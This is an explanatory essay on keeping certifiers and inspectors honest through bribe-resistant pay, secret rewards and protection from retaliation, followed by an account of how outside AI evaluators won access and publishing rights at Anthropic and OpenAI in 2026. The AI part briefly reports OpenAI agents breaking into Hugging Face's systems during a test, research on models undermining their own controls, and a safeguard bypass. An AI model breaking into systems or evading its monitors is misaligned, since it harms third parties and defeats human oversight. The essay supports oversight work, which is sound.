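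Only producers with good products buy an honest certificate. If all producers with quality above some x buy one, uncertified goods sell for their average quality, x/2. A producer with quality x is indifferent between buying and not buying, so x − p = x/2, which gives x = 2p. The certifier therefore sells a certificate with probability 1 − 2p and earns an average profit of (1 − 2p)(p − c) per period.

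A producer with a poor product can sell it uncertified for p, or for 1 with a false certificate of top quality. It would therefore pay a bribe of up to 1 − p. As before, let λ be the share of a bribe's value that disappears in the transfer. Let δ be the discount factor, meaning the value today of receiving 1 in the next period. The certifier stays honest if its future profits are worth at least as much as the bribe:

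δ(1 − 2p)(p − c)/(1 − δ) ≥ (1 − λ)(1 − p).

Suppose checking quality costs nothing, bribes lose no value, and the fee is 0.25, which maximizes an honest certifier's profit. The certifier earns 0.125 per period, and the largest bribe is 0.75. With a discount factor of 0.9, its future profits are worth 1.125, so it refuses the bribe. With a discount factor of 0.8, they are worth 0.5, so it accepts. The future profits equal the bribe when the discount factor is 6/7, or about 0.857.

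The next table shows how the required discount factor changes. The first four rows apply Strausz's condition, and the last extends it to lies that buyers may never discover.

| Situation | Certifier's profit per period | Value of the largest bribe | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee of 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.75 | 0.857 |
| Fee of 0.29 | 0.122 | 0.71 | 0.854 |
| Fee of 0.25, bribes lose 20% | 0.125 | 0.60 | 0.828 |
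| Fee of 0.25, two certifiers share the work | 0.063 | 0.75 | 0.923 |
| Fee of 0.25, buyers discover one lie in ten | 0.125 | 0.75 | 0.984 |

A certifier can find it easier to stay honest if it charges more than the most profitable fee. At a fee of 0.29 it earns slightly less, but more producers go without a certificate, so the average quality and price of uncertified goods rise. A producer with a poor product then gains less from a false certificate and offers a smaller bribe.

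Competition makes bribes more tempting. When two certifiers share the work, each has only half as much future profit to lose, but the bribe is as large as before. Strausz concludes that honest certification tends towards monopoly. The same reasoning explains why producers use outside certifiers instead of vouching for their own goods. A certifier that serves many producers has more to lose from one lie than a producer with few sales.

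The discount factor applies to the time between one job and the next. A laboratory that tests products every day hardly discounts tomorrow's fee, so it can easily meet the condition. A certifier with one large job a year may not meet it, especially if it might go out of business before the next job.

Pollrich and Wagner's *Informational opacity and honest certification* argues that a less detailed certificate may also help. Suppose the certifier in the first row announces only whether a product's quality is above 0.5. Products that pass sell for their average quality of 0.75, and the rest sell for 0.25. A false pass is then worth at most 0.5 instead of 0.75, and the required discount factor falls to 0.8.

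Reputation protects against capture only if lies come to light, and the last row of the table shows how quickly the protection weakens when they don't. It also depends on customers who want buyers to believe the certificate. In Gujarat, plants needed an audit to satisfy the law, so an auditor could win clients by being lenient. (Duflo and colleagues do cite some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy charged higher prices even there.)

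The model also leaves out threats. Its producers can always refuse to pay a bribe and buy an honest certificate instead, and each sells only once, so none can threaten to take future business elsewhere. If one firm provided most of the certifier's income, an honest report could cost the certifier the same future fees that are supposed to keep it honest.

A certifier can also cheat without taking a bribe, by skipping the work. In January 2002, the German government recalled the meat of 26,000 cattle after a laboratory ran 40,000 unreliable tests for BSE, or mad cow disease. Strausz says people mainly blamed the laboratory's cost-cutting. A price too low to pay for an honest inspection, as in Gujarat, is a warning sign, because a certifier that loses money on honest work has no future profit to protect.

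A regulator that assigns inspectors at random loses much of this protection, because a good reputation does not make an inspector more likely to be chosen. The regulator can restore some of the protection by removing inspectors from the list when backchecks expose false reports, if the fee is high enough that inspectors want to stay on it.

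## Hiding the inspector's pay and reports from the firm

A regulator can also disrupt a side contract by limiting what the firm knows. The firm can't tell how large a bribe to offer if it doesn't know how much an inspector stands to lose by lying. It also can't retaliate only against inspectors who complained if it doesn't know which ones did. The regulator creates both kinds of uncertainty deliberately, by following a random rule.

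### Secret pay

Suppose a firm would gain 5 from an offence but lose 10 if the inspector reported it. The firm decides whether to offend, then makes the inspector a single offer, which the inspector accepts if it is worth more than the reward for honesty.

If the firm knows the reward, the regulator has to set it at 5 to deter the offence. To bribe the inspector, the firm must then offer slightly more than 5, which uses up everything it gained from the offence. The earlier rule for fixed rewards would require 10, enough to stop every bribe, but deterring the offence takes less as long as the firm can see in advance that the bribe would cost too much.

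Now suppose the regulator draws the reward at random and tells only the inspector. If the inspector accepts an offer of b, the firm ends up with 5 − b. If the inspector refuses and reports, the firm ends up with 5 − 10 = −5. When the chance of acceptance is P, the firm's average gain from offending is

P(5 − b) − 5(1 − P) = P(10 − b) − 5.

This is zero or less if P is at most 5/(10 − b). The regulator wants to keep rewards as low as possible, and lower rewards make acceptance more likely, so it sets P at that limit.

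| Firm's offer | Chance that the inspector accepts | Firm's result if accepted | Firm's result if refused | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost 0 | 50% | 5 | −5 | 0 |
| 2 | 62.5% | 3 | −5 | 0 |
| 4 | 83.3% | 1 | −5 | 0 |
| 5 | 100% | 0 | – | 0 |

Half of the inspectors therefore get no reward, and the rest get between 0 and 5. The chance that the reward is above x is 1 − 5/(10 − x). Integrating this from x = 0 to x = 5 gives an average reward of 5 − 5 ln 2, or about 1.53. Secrecy reduces the average reward by more than two thirds.

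The scheme comes from Ortner and Chassang (2017), in *Making Corruption Harder*. In their model the inspector gets a wage instead of a reward for reporting, and the regulator fires any inspector it catches lying. If it catches a share q of lies, an inspector with a wage of w risks losing qw on average, which plays the part of the reward above. For an offence that gains the firm π and costs it k if reported, they find that the average secret wage is

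(π/q) × [1 − ((k − π)/π) × ln(k/(k − π))].

With π = 5 and k = 10, this is 5(1 − ln 2)/q, which is the figure of 1.53 divided by q. If the regulator catches a fifth of all lies, it must pay either a known wage of 25 or secret wages that average about 7.7.

The regulator pays the inspector's wages even if there is never anything to report. A reward paid only for reports would cost nothing once it had deterred every offence, but the threat of losing a wage discourages false accusations as well as cover-ups.

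Secrecy saves more when the penalty is heavier, because a refused bribe then does the firm more harm. The average stake has to be about 3.2 if a report costs the firm 6, but it can fall to about 0.7 if a report costs 20. Harsher punishment makes it cheaper to keep an inspector honest, the reverse of what Kofman and Lawarree found.

A simpler version gives half the inspectors a stake of 5 and the rest nothing, for an average of 2.5. Ortner and Chassang compare this to an elite group of inspectors who are hard to corrupt. In Operation Ampscam, New York police officers posed as electrical inspectors and arrested contractors who offered them money to approve poor work. A contractor who knew that some inspectors were police officers would have had to choose between offering a bribe large enough to tempt any inspector and risking arrest.

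Secret pay helps most when the firm has strong bargaining power. If the inspector could set the bribe, the inspector would demand at least the 10 that the firm saves by avoiding a report, and the offence would never be worthwhile. In Mookherjee and Tsumagari's model, the firm also has the advantage of knowing everything the inspector knows, which secret pay would remove. This doesn't overturn their result about powerful firms, which concerns hidden costs and public contracts, but it suggests that a regulator facing such a firm might try secret pay.

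Ortner and Chassang also consider inspectors who can commit to accusing an innocent firm unless it pays. They find that random pay can still reduce the cost of corruption.

### When secret pay backfires

Inspectors also differ in how much lying troubles them, and the firm can't see this either. The regulator may help the firm by adding more uncertainty.

Suppose an inspector takes a bribe only if it exceeds the pay they have at stake plus the value they place on their scruples. That value lies between 0 and 10, and low values are rare, so the chance that it is less than x is (x/10)². If every inspector has 2 at stake, a bribe of 7 persuades those whose scruples are worth less than 5, or 25% of them. If the regulator spends the same amount but secretly gives half of the inspectors a stake of 4 and the others nothing, the same bribe persuades 9% of the first group and 49% of the second, which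 raises the overall share to 29%.

If weak scruples are common, the effect reverses. When the chance that scruples are worth less than x is √(x/10), the same change reduces the share of inspectors who accept from 71% to 69%. Ortner and Chassang prove that for a given budget, random pay is better if this chance rises quickly at first and then levels off (a concave curve), while fixed pay is better if it rises slowly and then faster (a convex curve).

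A regulator is unlikely to know which case it is in, and it can't find out by counting reports before and after a change in pay, because more reports could mean either that firms commit more offences or that inspectors refuse more bribes.

Ortner and Chassang propose comparing inspectors who have different pay under the same policy. Suppose inspectors with low, middle and high stakes report an offence in 2%, 3% and 6% of inspections respectively, and the middle stake is halfway between the other two. Replacing some middle stakes with equal numbers of low and high ones costs nothing extra. Firms can't tell the inspectors apart, so until firms adjust their behaviour, the replacements would report offences in 4% of inspections instead of 3%.

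The extra reports would come from inspectors who refuse bribes that others would have taken, so offending becomes less profitable. Ortner and Chassang prove that a small change of this kind reduces offending. The total number of reports may later fall because there are fewer offences to report. The regulator doesn't need to verify any report to use this test, but must assume that random pay doesn't itself make inspectors more willing to take bribes, for example because they find it unfair.

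### Getting the inspector's signal for free

Ortner and Chassang take the firm's gains and losses as given. *Sweet Lemons* (von Negenborn and Pollrich, 2020) shows that a regulator can do better if it controls payments to both the inspector and the firm. Even when only those two see the inspector's signal and can collude, the regulator can achieve any result it could achieve if the signal were public, while paying the inspector nothing on average.

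For example, suppose the true signal is "low", and the firm would gain 10 if both parties reported "high". The regulator tosses a coin to pick one of the two signals and tells only the inspector which it picked. If both report the picked signal, the inspector gets a bonus of 12 and the firm pays 24. The regulator balances this by charging the inspector 6 in advance and giving the firm 12. If both report honestly, the picked signal is the true one half the time, so these payments average zero for each.

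| Signal the regulator picked | Inspector's gain from a joint lie | Firm's gain from a joint lie |
|---|---|---|
| "Low" (the truth) | −12 | 34 |
| "High" (the lie) | 12 | −14 |

The firm doesn't know what the regulator picked. If it knew the pick was "low", it could pay the inspector, say, 20 to lie, and both would profit. Without knowing, it can't bribe profitably. An offer below 12 attracts only an inspector who would get a bonus for a "high" report, and then the firm loses 14 as well as the bribe. An offer above 12 attracts every inspector, but the firm then gains only 10 on average from the lie, which is less than the bribe.

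When the bonus is on "high", the inspector could even offer to pay the firm to cooperate. But the inspector would pay at most 12, and the firm would need 14.

Von Negenborn and Pollrich compare this to the market for used cars, in which buyers who can't recognise a bad car may refuse to buy at any price. They also prove that no other side contract between the inspector and the firm would work, however complicated.

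The proof assumes the firm and the inspector settle the bribe before they learn what the regulator pays them, and can't adjust it afterwards. If the inspector could later prove whether the bonus had arrived, the two could make the bribe depend on it and the scheme would fail. The inspector is less likely to be able to prove this when their pay covers many jobs and doesn't show what each one earned. The firm must also be indifferent to risk, since its payments vary by 24 for reasons it can't control.

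The scheme also assumes weak collusion. It penalizes both parties heavily if their reports differ, so that neither lies alone. A firm that could commit to making a mismatched report might use that penalty to threaten the inspector, as it could under the contracts that Mookherjee and Tsumagari had to fix.

### Keeping the random rule secret and credible

Mookherjee and Tsumagari exclude secret pay from their model because, they note, public procurement and regulation commonly require both the firm's and the inspector's contracts to be public.

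A regulator may be able to publish the wage and still keep the amount at stake secret. In Ortner and Chassang's model, that amount is the wage multiplied by the chance of detecting a lie, so the regulator can vary it secretly by changing how closely it checks each inspector. If the wage is 25 and the detection rate is also known, the regulator has to catch 20% of lies. If it secretly varies the rate between 0 and 20%, an average of about 6% is enough. A pollution board could do this by repeating some auditors' readings far more often than others'. Honest inspectors would all earn the same, which avoids the unfairness of random wages. But this wouldn't work if the law also required the board to publish its plan for checks.

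Even without disclosure rules, inspectors might try to tell the firm how much they have to lose. Their word alone wouldn't be convincing, because inspectors with little to lose would exaggerate to attract a larger bribe. But secrecy fails if inspectors can show proof, such as a payslip.

The regulator must also keep its promise to pay some inspectors well. Once firms believe that some inspectors have a high wage, the regulator could save money by giving everyone a low one. Ortner and Chassang suggest that it fix the total wage budget before dividing it among inspectors, so that it can't save money by cheating on the division. Von Negenborn and Pollrich describe a version of their scheme in which every draw costs the regulator the same on average, so it has no reason to fake the draw.

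Firms already face similar uncertainty in ordinary audits. Von Negenborn and Pollrich give the example of Horizon 2020, a European Union research programme, where an organisation facing an audit doesn't know whether the auditors noticed something odd in its data or are making a routine check. Such uncertainty can also protect a person who reported a problem.

### Protecting the inspector from retaliation

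If a regulator acts only when an inspector complains, every intervention reveals a complaint. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, study a firm that uses this to silence the inspector. The firm can't see the inspector's report, but it can see whether the regulator intervenes, and it can commit to harming the inspector if that happens. It might sue the inspector or damage their career. An AI developer might refuse an evaluator access to its next model.

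If the threat works, the inspector stays silent, the regulator does nothing, and the firm spends nothing because it never has to carry out the threat. A bribe would cost more, since the firm would have to pay it every time the inspector stayed silent.

The regulator can make the threat harder for the firm to maintain by sometimes intervening without a complaint. To keep its threat credible, the firm must then sometimes punish an inspector who stayed silent. The inspector also has less reason to stay silent, because the firm may punish them anyway.

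In one of Chassang and Padró i Miquel's examples, an offence again gains the firm 5, and an intervention costs an offending firm 10. An intervention against an offender is worth 4 to an inspector who complained and 1 to an inspector who didn't. Inflicting harm of r on the inspector costs the firm 20r. Let s₁ be the chance that the regulator intervenes after a complaint and s₀ the chance that it intervenes without one. An inspector who knows of an offence compares

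s₁(4 − r) from complaining with s₀(1 − r) from staying silent.

To silence the inspector, the firm must threaten harm of at least

r = (4s₁ − s₀)/(s₁ − s₀).

An offending firm that makes this threat still faces an intervention with probability s₀, in which case it pays both the penalty and the cost of retaliating. On average it loses s₀(10 + 20r). The table shows the result for several policies.

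| Chance of intervention after a complaint | Chance without a complaint | Harm the firm must threaten | Firm's gain from offending and silencing the inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 4.00 | 5.0 |
| 100% | 2% | 4.06 | 3.2 |
| 100% | 5% | 4.16 | 0.3 |
| 50% | 5.2% | 4.35 | 0 |

The last policy is best for the regulator in this example. Under it, an offending firm also gains nothing by letting the inspector complain, because half the time the firm then loses 10. No firm offends and no inspector suffers retaliation, but the regulator has to intervene against about one innocent firm in twenty.

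The regulator ignores half of all complaints because this lets it intervene against 5.2% of firms with no complaint against them, instead of the 5.4% needed if it acted on every complaint. When complaints make less difference to the chance of an intervention, the firm has to threaten more harm to silence the inspector, so the regulator can deter the firm with slightly fewer unprompted interventions. The reduction is small, and a regulator that would find it hard to defend ignoring complaints could reasonably act on all of them.

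Chassang and Padró i Miquel offer the regulation of company accounts in the United Kingdom as an anecdote that may illustrate the effect. Until 2004, the Financial Reporting Review Panel investigated a company's accounts only after a complaint. A company under investigation could therefore suspect that its own auditor, who depended on it for future work, had complained. The panel then began to investigate 180 to 270 companies a year whether or not anyone had complained, and complaints rose from an average of 4 a year to 50. But Europe was also unifying its accounting standards at the time.

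Unprompted interventions can also do harm. If they burden honest firms, they reduce the benefit of obeying the rules, and some firms may start breaking them. They also help conceal an inspector who makes a false complaint to hurt an innocent firm. Chassang and Padró i Miquel construct examples of both.

### What complaints can reveal without proof

A regulator that receives no complaints can't tell whether firms are behaving well or have frightened their inspectors. Chassang and Padró i Miquel prove that under any single policy that leaves some chance of intervention whether or not an inspector complains, any number of complaints is consistent with any amount of wrongdoing. They mention eBay's early feedback system, in which buyers and sellers could retaliate against each other and 99.1% of feedback was positive.

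The regulator can learn more by raising both chances of intervention in the same proportion. Suppose it has been intervening after 20% of complaints and in 4% of cases without one, and it raises these rates to 40% and 8%. Once everyone has adjusted, the share of inspections that lead to a complaint falls from 30% to 18%. The regulator can conclude, without verifying any complaints, that the share of firms that offend has fallen by at least 12 percentage points.

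To see why, consider a firm that offends under both policies. Doubling both rates doubles the firm's expected loss whether it lets the inspector complain or silences the inspector, so it makes the same choice as before. Both sides of the inspector's comparison also double, so the inspector sends the same report. The same reasoning applies to a firm that is honest under both policies. Complaints can therefore change only if some firms change their conduct.

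These firms can only have switched from offending to being honest, because the expected losses have doubled while the gain from the offence has not. A 12-point rise in complaints would imply the same. Complaints could rise if offending firms had been silencing inspectors who held a grudge, and stopped once they had nothing to hide.

The result gives a minimum, since some firms may stop offending without any effect on complaints. It holds for inspectors with different motives, including malicious ones, as long as no inspector prefers lying to telling the truth when both are equally likely to lead to an intervention. Chassang and Padró i Miquel conclude from it that the regulator should first bring the two rates close enough together that inspectors begin to complain, and then raise both in proportion until complaints fall to an acceptable level.

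If a regulator with several informants waits until enough of them complain, and never intervenes without a complaint, an offending firm can silence them all with threats it never has to carry out. Pei and Strulovici (2020), in *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility*, also find that when punishment is severe and a court combines accusations to decide whether a defendant committed at least one offence, witness reports can become almost uninformative and offences frequent. Offenders then act so that when one witness has something to report, the others are less likely to have anything to report.

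### Adding the noise before the regulator sees the reports

Random intervention requires a regulator to act against its own judgement, sometimes investigating a firm when nobody has complained and sometimes leaving it alone when somebody has. A regulator that follows its own judgement instead will soon intervene only after complaints, and firms can then silence inspectors again.

Chassang and Padró i Miquel suggest building the randomness into the system that records complaints. For example, the system could record every real complaint and turn 20% of the "no complaint" answers into complaints. The regulator then investigates every recorded complaint without knowing which are real. It can still estimate the share of inspectors who complained. If the system records complaints in 28% of cases, the estimate is (28% − 20%)/(100% − 20%), or 10%.

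The system has to change the answers itself. In randomised response, an older method, people answering a survey follow a private instruction, such as to say "yes" if a coin lands heads and otherwise tell the truth. But a frightened inspector can ignore the coin and always say "no". *Secure Survey Design in Organizations* (Chassang and Zehnder, 2024) shows that in theory this method works no better than asking directly when people fear retaliation. In the paper's laboratory experiments, changing the answers automatically, called hard garbling, worked better than asking directly.

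Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (*Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, 2023) tested hard garbling in phone surveys of workers at a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh. The table gives the share of workers who reported each problem when asked directly and the share implied by the increases the study found.

| Problem | Direct question | Hard garbling |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | About 5.9% |
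| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | About 6.7% |
| Threats | 9.9% | About 14.4% |

In a later abstract of the study, González Torres, Boudreau and colleagues add that workers did not report more when interviewers tried to build rapport or left out questions that identified their team. The results support the idea that people speak more freely when nobody can be sure what they said. The study didn't test whether an inspector would resist a threat from a firm determined to find out what the inspector had reported.

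Such a firm may have other ways to tell a real complaint from an invented one. If investigators start by asking about a test result that only the inspector had seen, the firm knows who complained, even if the regulator also investigates many other firms at random. Investigators therefore need to ask the same opening questions and request the same records in every case, even when they have a detailed complaint.

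## How AI evaluators get access, money and permission to publish

Outsiders can test an unreleased AI model, or read the records of its behavior in training, only if the developer gives them access. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, no law required developers to give outside evaluators access in autumn 2026, and the European Union's AI Act only recommended it. Developers therefore choose their evaluators, and the two sides negotiate what the evaluator can see and publish. A developer that dislikes the results can decline to work with the evaluator again.

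The field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) and Redwood Research are nonprofits that work on the risk of people losing control of AI. SecureBio tests what models can do in biology, and Apollo Research looks for models that secretly work against their developers' intentions.

### Testing just before release

Outside evaluators have often tested models only days or weeks before release. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies the capabilities of AI systems, told NPR that evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. SecureBio and OpenAI agreed on five business days for testing OpenAI's Astra model, but SecureBio received four and reduced the scope of its assessment to fit.

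Government evaluators face similar limits. The UK's AI Security Institute took six hours to find a general way around the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that outside testing it had arranged confirmed this. But the institute could not properly test the final version, as Transformer reported in *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), so the public had to rely on OpenAI's claim that the fix worked.

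An evaluator can also refuse to give a verdict. Apollo Research says in *Scheming research* that it declined to provide any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026.

More time before release would not solve every problem. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the worst risks arise while a developer is still training a model or using it internally. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of the software company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. Apollo says that testing a finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier. The danger also depends on how well the developer monitors its models, which an evaluator cannot learn just by questioning the model.

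Evaluators need to keep their test questions secret, since a developer that knew them could train its model to pass. Google DeepMind researchers have described a method that hides an evaluator's questions from Google. They expect it to matter most for cybersecurity tests and tests by government bodies, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

Evaluators have needed permission to publish results from testing unreleased models. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI printed extracts from its contracts with outside testers. Under these terms, anything a tester produced by using an unreleased model, including the tester's own results, was OpenAI's confidential information, and the tester needed written approval to publish. The contract terms were also confidential, so a tester could not freely tell readers what it had agreed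 to.

OpenAI said it reviewed publications to protect confidential information and check facts. Under one of the extracts, researchers did not need approval to publish noncommercial work on the publicly released version of a model, but this applied only after the developer had decided to release it.

### Two reviews inside OpenAI

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI let people from METR and Redwood work on its premises for two separate reviews. The first, a pilot review of its internal systems, ran from 21 July to 11 August with one researcher from each organisation. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers, who used OpenAI devices that never left the building. Soni and Mehraj write for Reuters that OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. They add that METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what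 OpenAI had removed.

The other review examined the Hugging Face attack. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) explain that OpenAI set the range of dates they could investigate and excluded earlier incidents from training. OpenAI could again redact any non-public information. But this time the evaluators could describe the terms of their work, and the report opens with their statement that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it.

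The two reviews overlapped and involved the same developer and the same two nonprofits, but only readers of the Hugging Face report could learn whether important information was missing. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations than they had in the pilot.

Access also grew during the Hugging Face investigation because the evaluators pointed out a gap in the data. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit. It invited the evaluators back after they raised questions about the data, and again after they noted in their second report to the company that the data was incomplete. On the last visit, OpenAI gave them a fuller set of transcripts. They spent six days on site in total.

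### The dispute over editorial control

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to accept embedded evaluators, meaning outside evaluators who work inside a developer with access to its systems, documents and staff. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said these evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access", and the company said they should have "editorial independence".

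In mid-October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had privately asked for much more control. Two unnamed people familiar with the talks said that as late as 5 October, the companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. One of the two people said the talks also covered having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

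Both companies disputed at least part of this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators that had worked with it before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said it usually redacted confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

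The Reuters account could still be largely correct despite these replies. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over some evaluators, and a company can shape a report through redactions without approving its full text. One of the Reuters sources said that Anthropic's position had changed by 8 October, so we can't infer what it asked for earlier from the terms it later announced.

Trade secrets and safety evidence can be hard to separate. A model's internal design is one of a developer's most valuable secrets, but some designs let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, which makes its behaviour harder to monitor. An evaluator who cannot discuss the design may be unable to explain why a monitoring system is likely to fail.

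Evaluators set out their minimum conditions in a public letter in September. They asked for independent control of their findings, broad access to developers and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI.

### Anthropic's agreements

Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. The team's six members have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

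Anthropic said it cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or Anthropic's practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can question these in public as long as it does not reveal the redacted information. If Anthropic removed the main evidence for a finding, METR could therefore tell readers that it disagreed with the redaction.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators, and METR has the highest. At the lowest tier, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is at this tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after the review.

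A month earlier, Anthropic had named its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. The two companies announced the partnership before they had settled what Faculty could see or how it would report its findings. In October, Anthropic said that all its partnerships except METR's were at an early stage, with more limited rights.

### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

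OpenAI announced its own agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies AI systems, and Goodfire is a company that analyses what happens inside models as they work. OpenAI said the agreements also supported its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge that it and other developers signed in September, as ITPro reported in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

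The table compares these agreements with the earlier ones. In every case the developer chose the evaluator and, unless a law requires access, can decline to renew the agreement.

| Developer and evaluator | Payment | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: METR and Redwood, pilot review | METR's policy is to refuse payment | One researcher each, over three weeks | Broad summary; OpenAI can redact, and evaluators cannot independently disclose this |
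| OpenAI: METR and Redwood, Hugging Face attack | None, but free use of models | Six days; OpenAI set the dates under investigation | OpenAI can redact; evaluators can state whether important information is missing |
| Anthropic: Faculty | Anthropic pays | Unsettled in October | Anthropic reserves approval over new evaluators' reports |
| Anthropic: METR | METR's policy is to refuse payment | Six staff, with roughly the access of Anthropic's risk teams | No veto; METR can publicly question redactions |
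| OpenAI: Apollo | OpenAI's policy is to offer payment | Six staff for four months; agreed models, periods and questions | Two reports; Apollo can explain the effect of redactions |
| OpenAI: METR, new assessment | METR's policy is to refuse payment | Records and versions of the model from one large training run | OpenAI's practice is to redact confidential information |
| OpenAI: Transluce | OpenAI's policy is to offer payment | Six weeks; selected models and OpenAI's own alignment tests | Public findings, but no results on models used only internally |
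| OpenAI: Goodfire | OpenAI's policy is to offer payment | Model internals during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire will also publish findings |

METR's new assessment covers OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. METR can decide what to look for within that run and how to test for it. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey of misbehaviour. The two organisations also agreed in principle on a review of OpenAI's monitoring systems, without settling its scope.

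Transluce will examine whether OpenAI's own tests would detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce staff will work on site for six weeks. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow this with about eight weeks of work in early 2027, including a look at how test results affect decisions to release a model.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, welcomed the agreements but pointed out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. For example, an evaluator might confirm that OpenAI's tests are good without learning whether managers ignored a bad result.

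### What Apollo can report

In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research says it will investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. It plans to study whether training encourages this, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone monitoring the models' reasoning would notice.

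OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for security reasons, to protect intellectual property or because sharing it is technically infeasible. It can also ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including the evidence behind a conclusion. OpenAI agreed not to withhold information or ask for its removal merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

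Suppose Apollo found that a training run had rewarded a model for hiding its mistakes. If the transcripts that proved this revealed trade secrets, OpenAI could ask Apollo to remove them. Apollo could still publish the conclusion and say that important evidence had been left out. Readers would know how much they were taking on trust, but they could not check the evidence.

The rules on employees' statements are stricter. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week. If Apollo has the monitor's logs, it can check the claim and report it. If the logs fall outside the agreed dates and OpenAI will not confirm the claim, Apollo can say only that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions.

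OpenAI also selects the employees that Apollo can talk to, although Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee therefore could not report a problem to Apollo without OpenAI's knowledge.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told WXPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to OpenAI's employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She said these conversations help outsiders find out what they have missed. None of the four could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for such work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships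 over time.

Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, adds in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of the evaluator's team. Under these restrictions, evaluators get far less than the employee-like access Altman promised, since an ordinary employee can talk to colleagues without asking the company to approve each one.

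### Who pays the evaluators

OpenAI said in 2025 that it offers to pay all of its outside assessors, in money or free use of its models, and that payment never depends on the results. Some assessors decline payment. Those that accept may still hope that OpenAI will hire them again.

METR took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used about $400,000 worth. They needed the models because they had a few weeks to analyse over a thousand very long transcripts and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents. A nonprofit that refuses a fee can therefore still depend on a developer for an expensive part of its work.

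Anthropic pays Accenture directly for Faculty's work, and has discussed pilots that nonprofits would fund themselves. Accenture and Anthropic also have a joint business group, announced in December 2025, that promotes Anthropic's tools to companies. Evaluators argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with the developer it assesses, Tom's Guide reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. According to NPR, the companies' press releases on the evaluation did not address the potential conflict of interest.

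Under Anthropic's criteria for independence, evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. A large consulting firm such as Accenture can accept a fee from Anthropic without depending on the company. But Accenture could lose sales as well as evaluation work if a critical report damaged the relationship, whereas METR has no such sales to lose.

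Goodfire's position is unusual because OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion. Mowshowitz, citing *The Information*, says Goodfire turned the offer down. He thinks Goodfire's assessment looks much like contract work for OpenAI, because its main audience is OpenAI's researchers.

### The three dismissed researchers

Evaluators working inside a developer rely on its employees to explain its systems and tell them where to look. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on the case.

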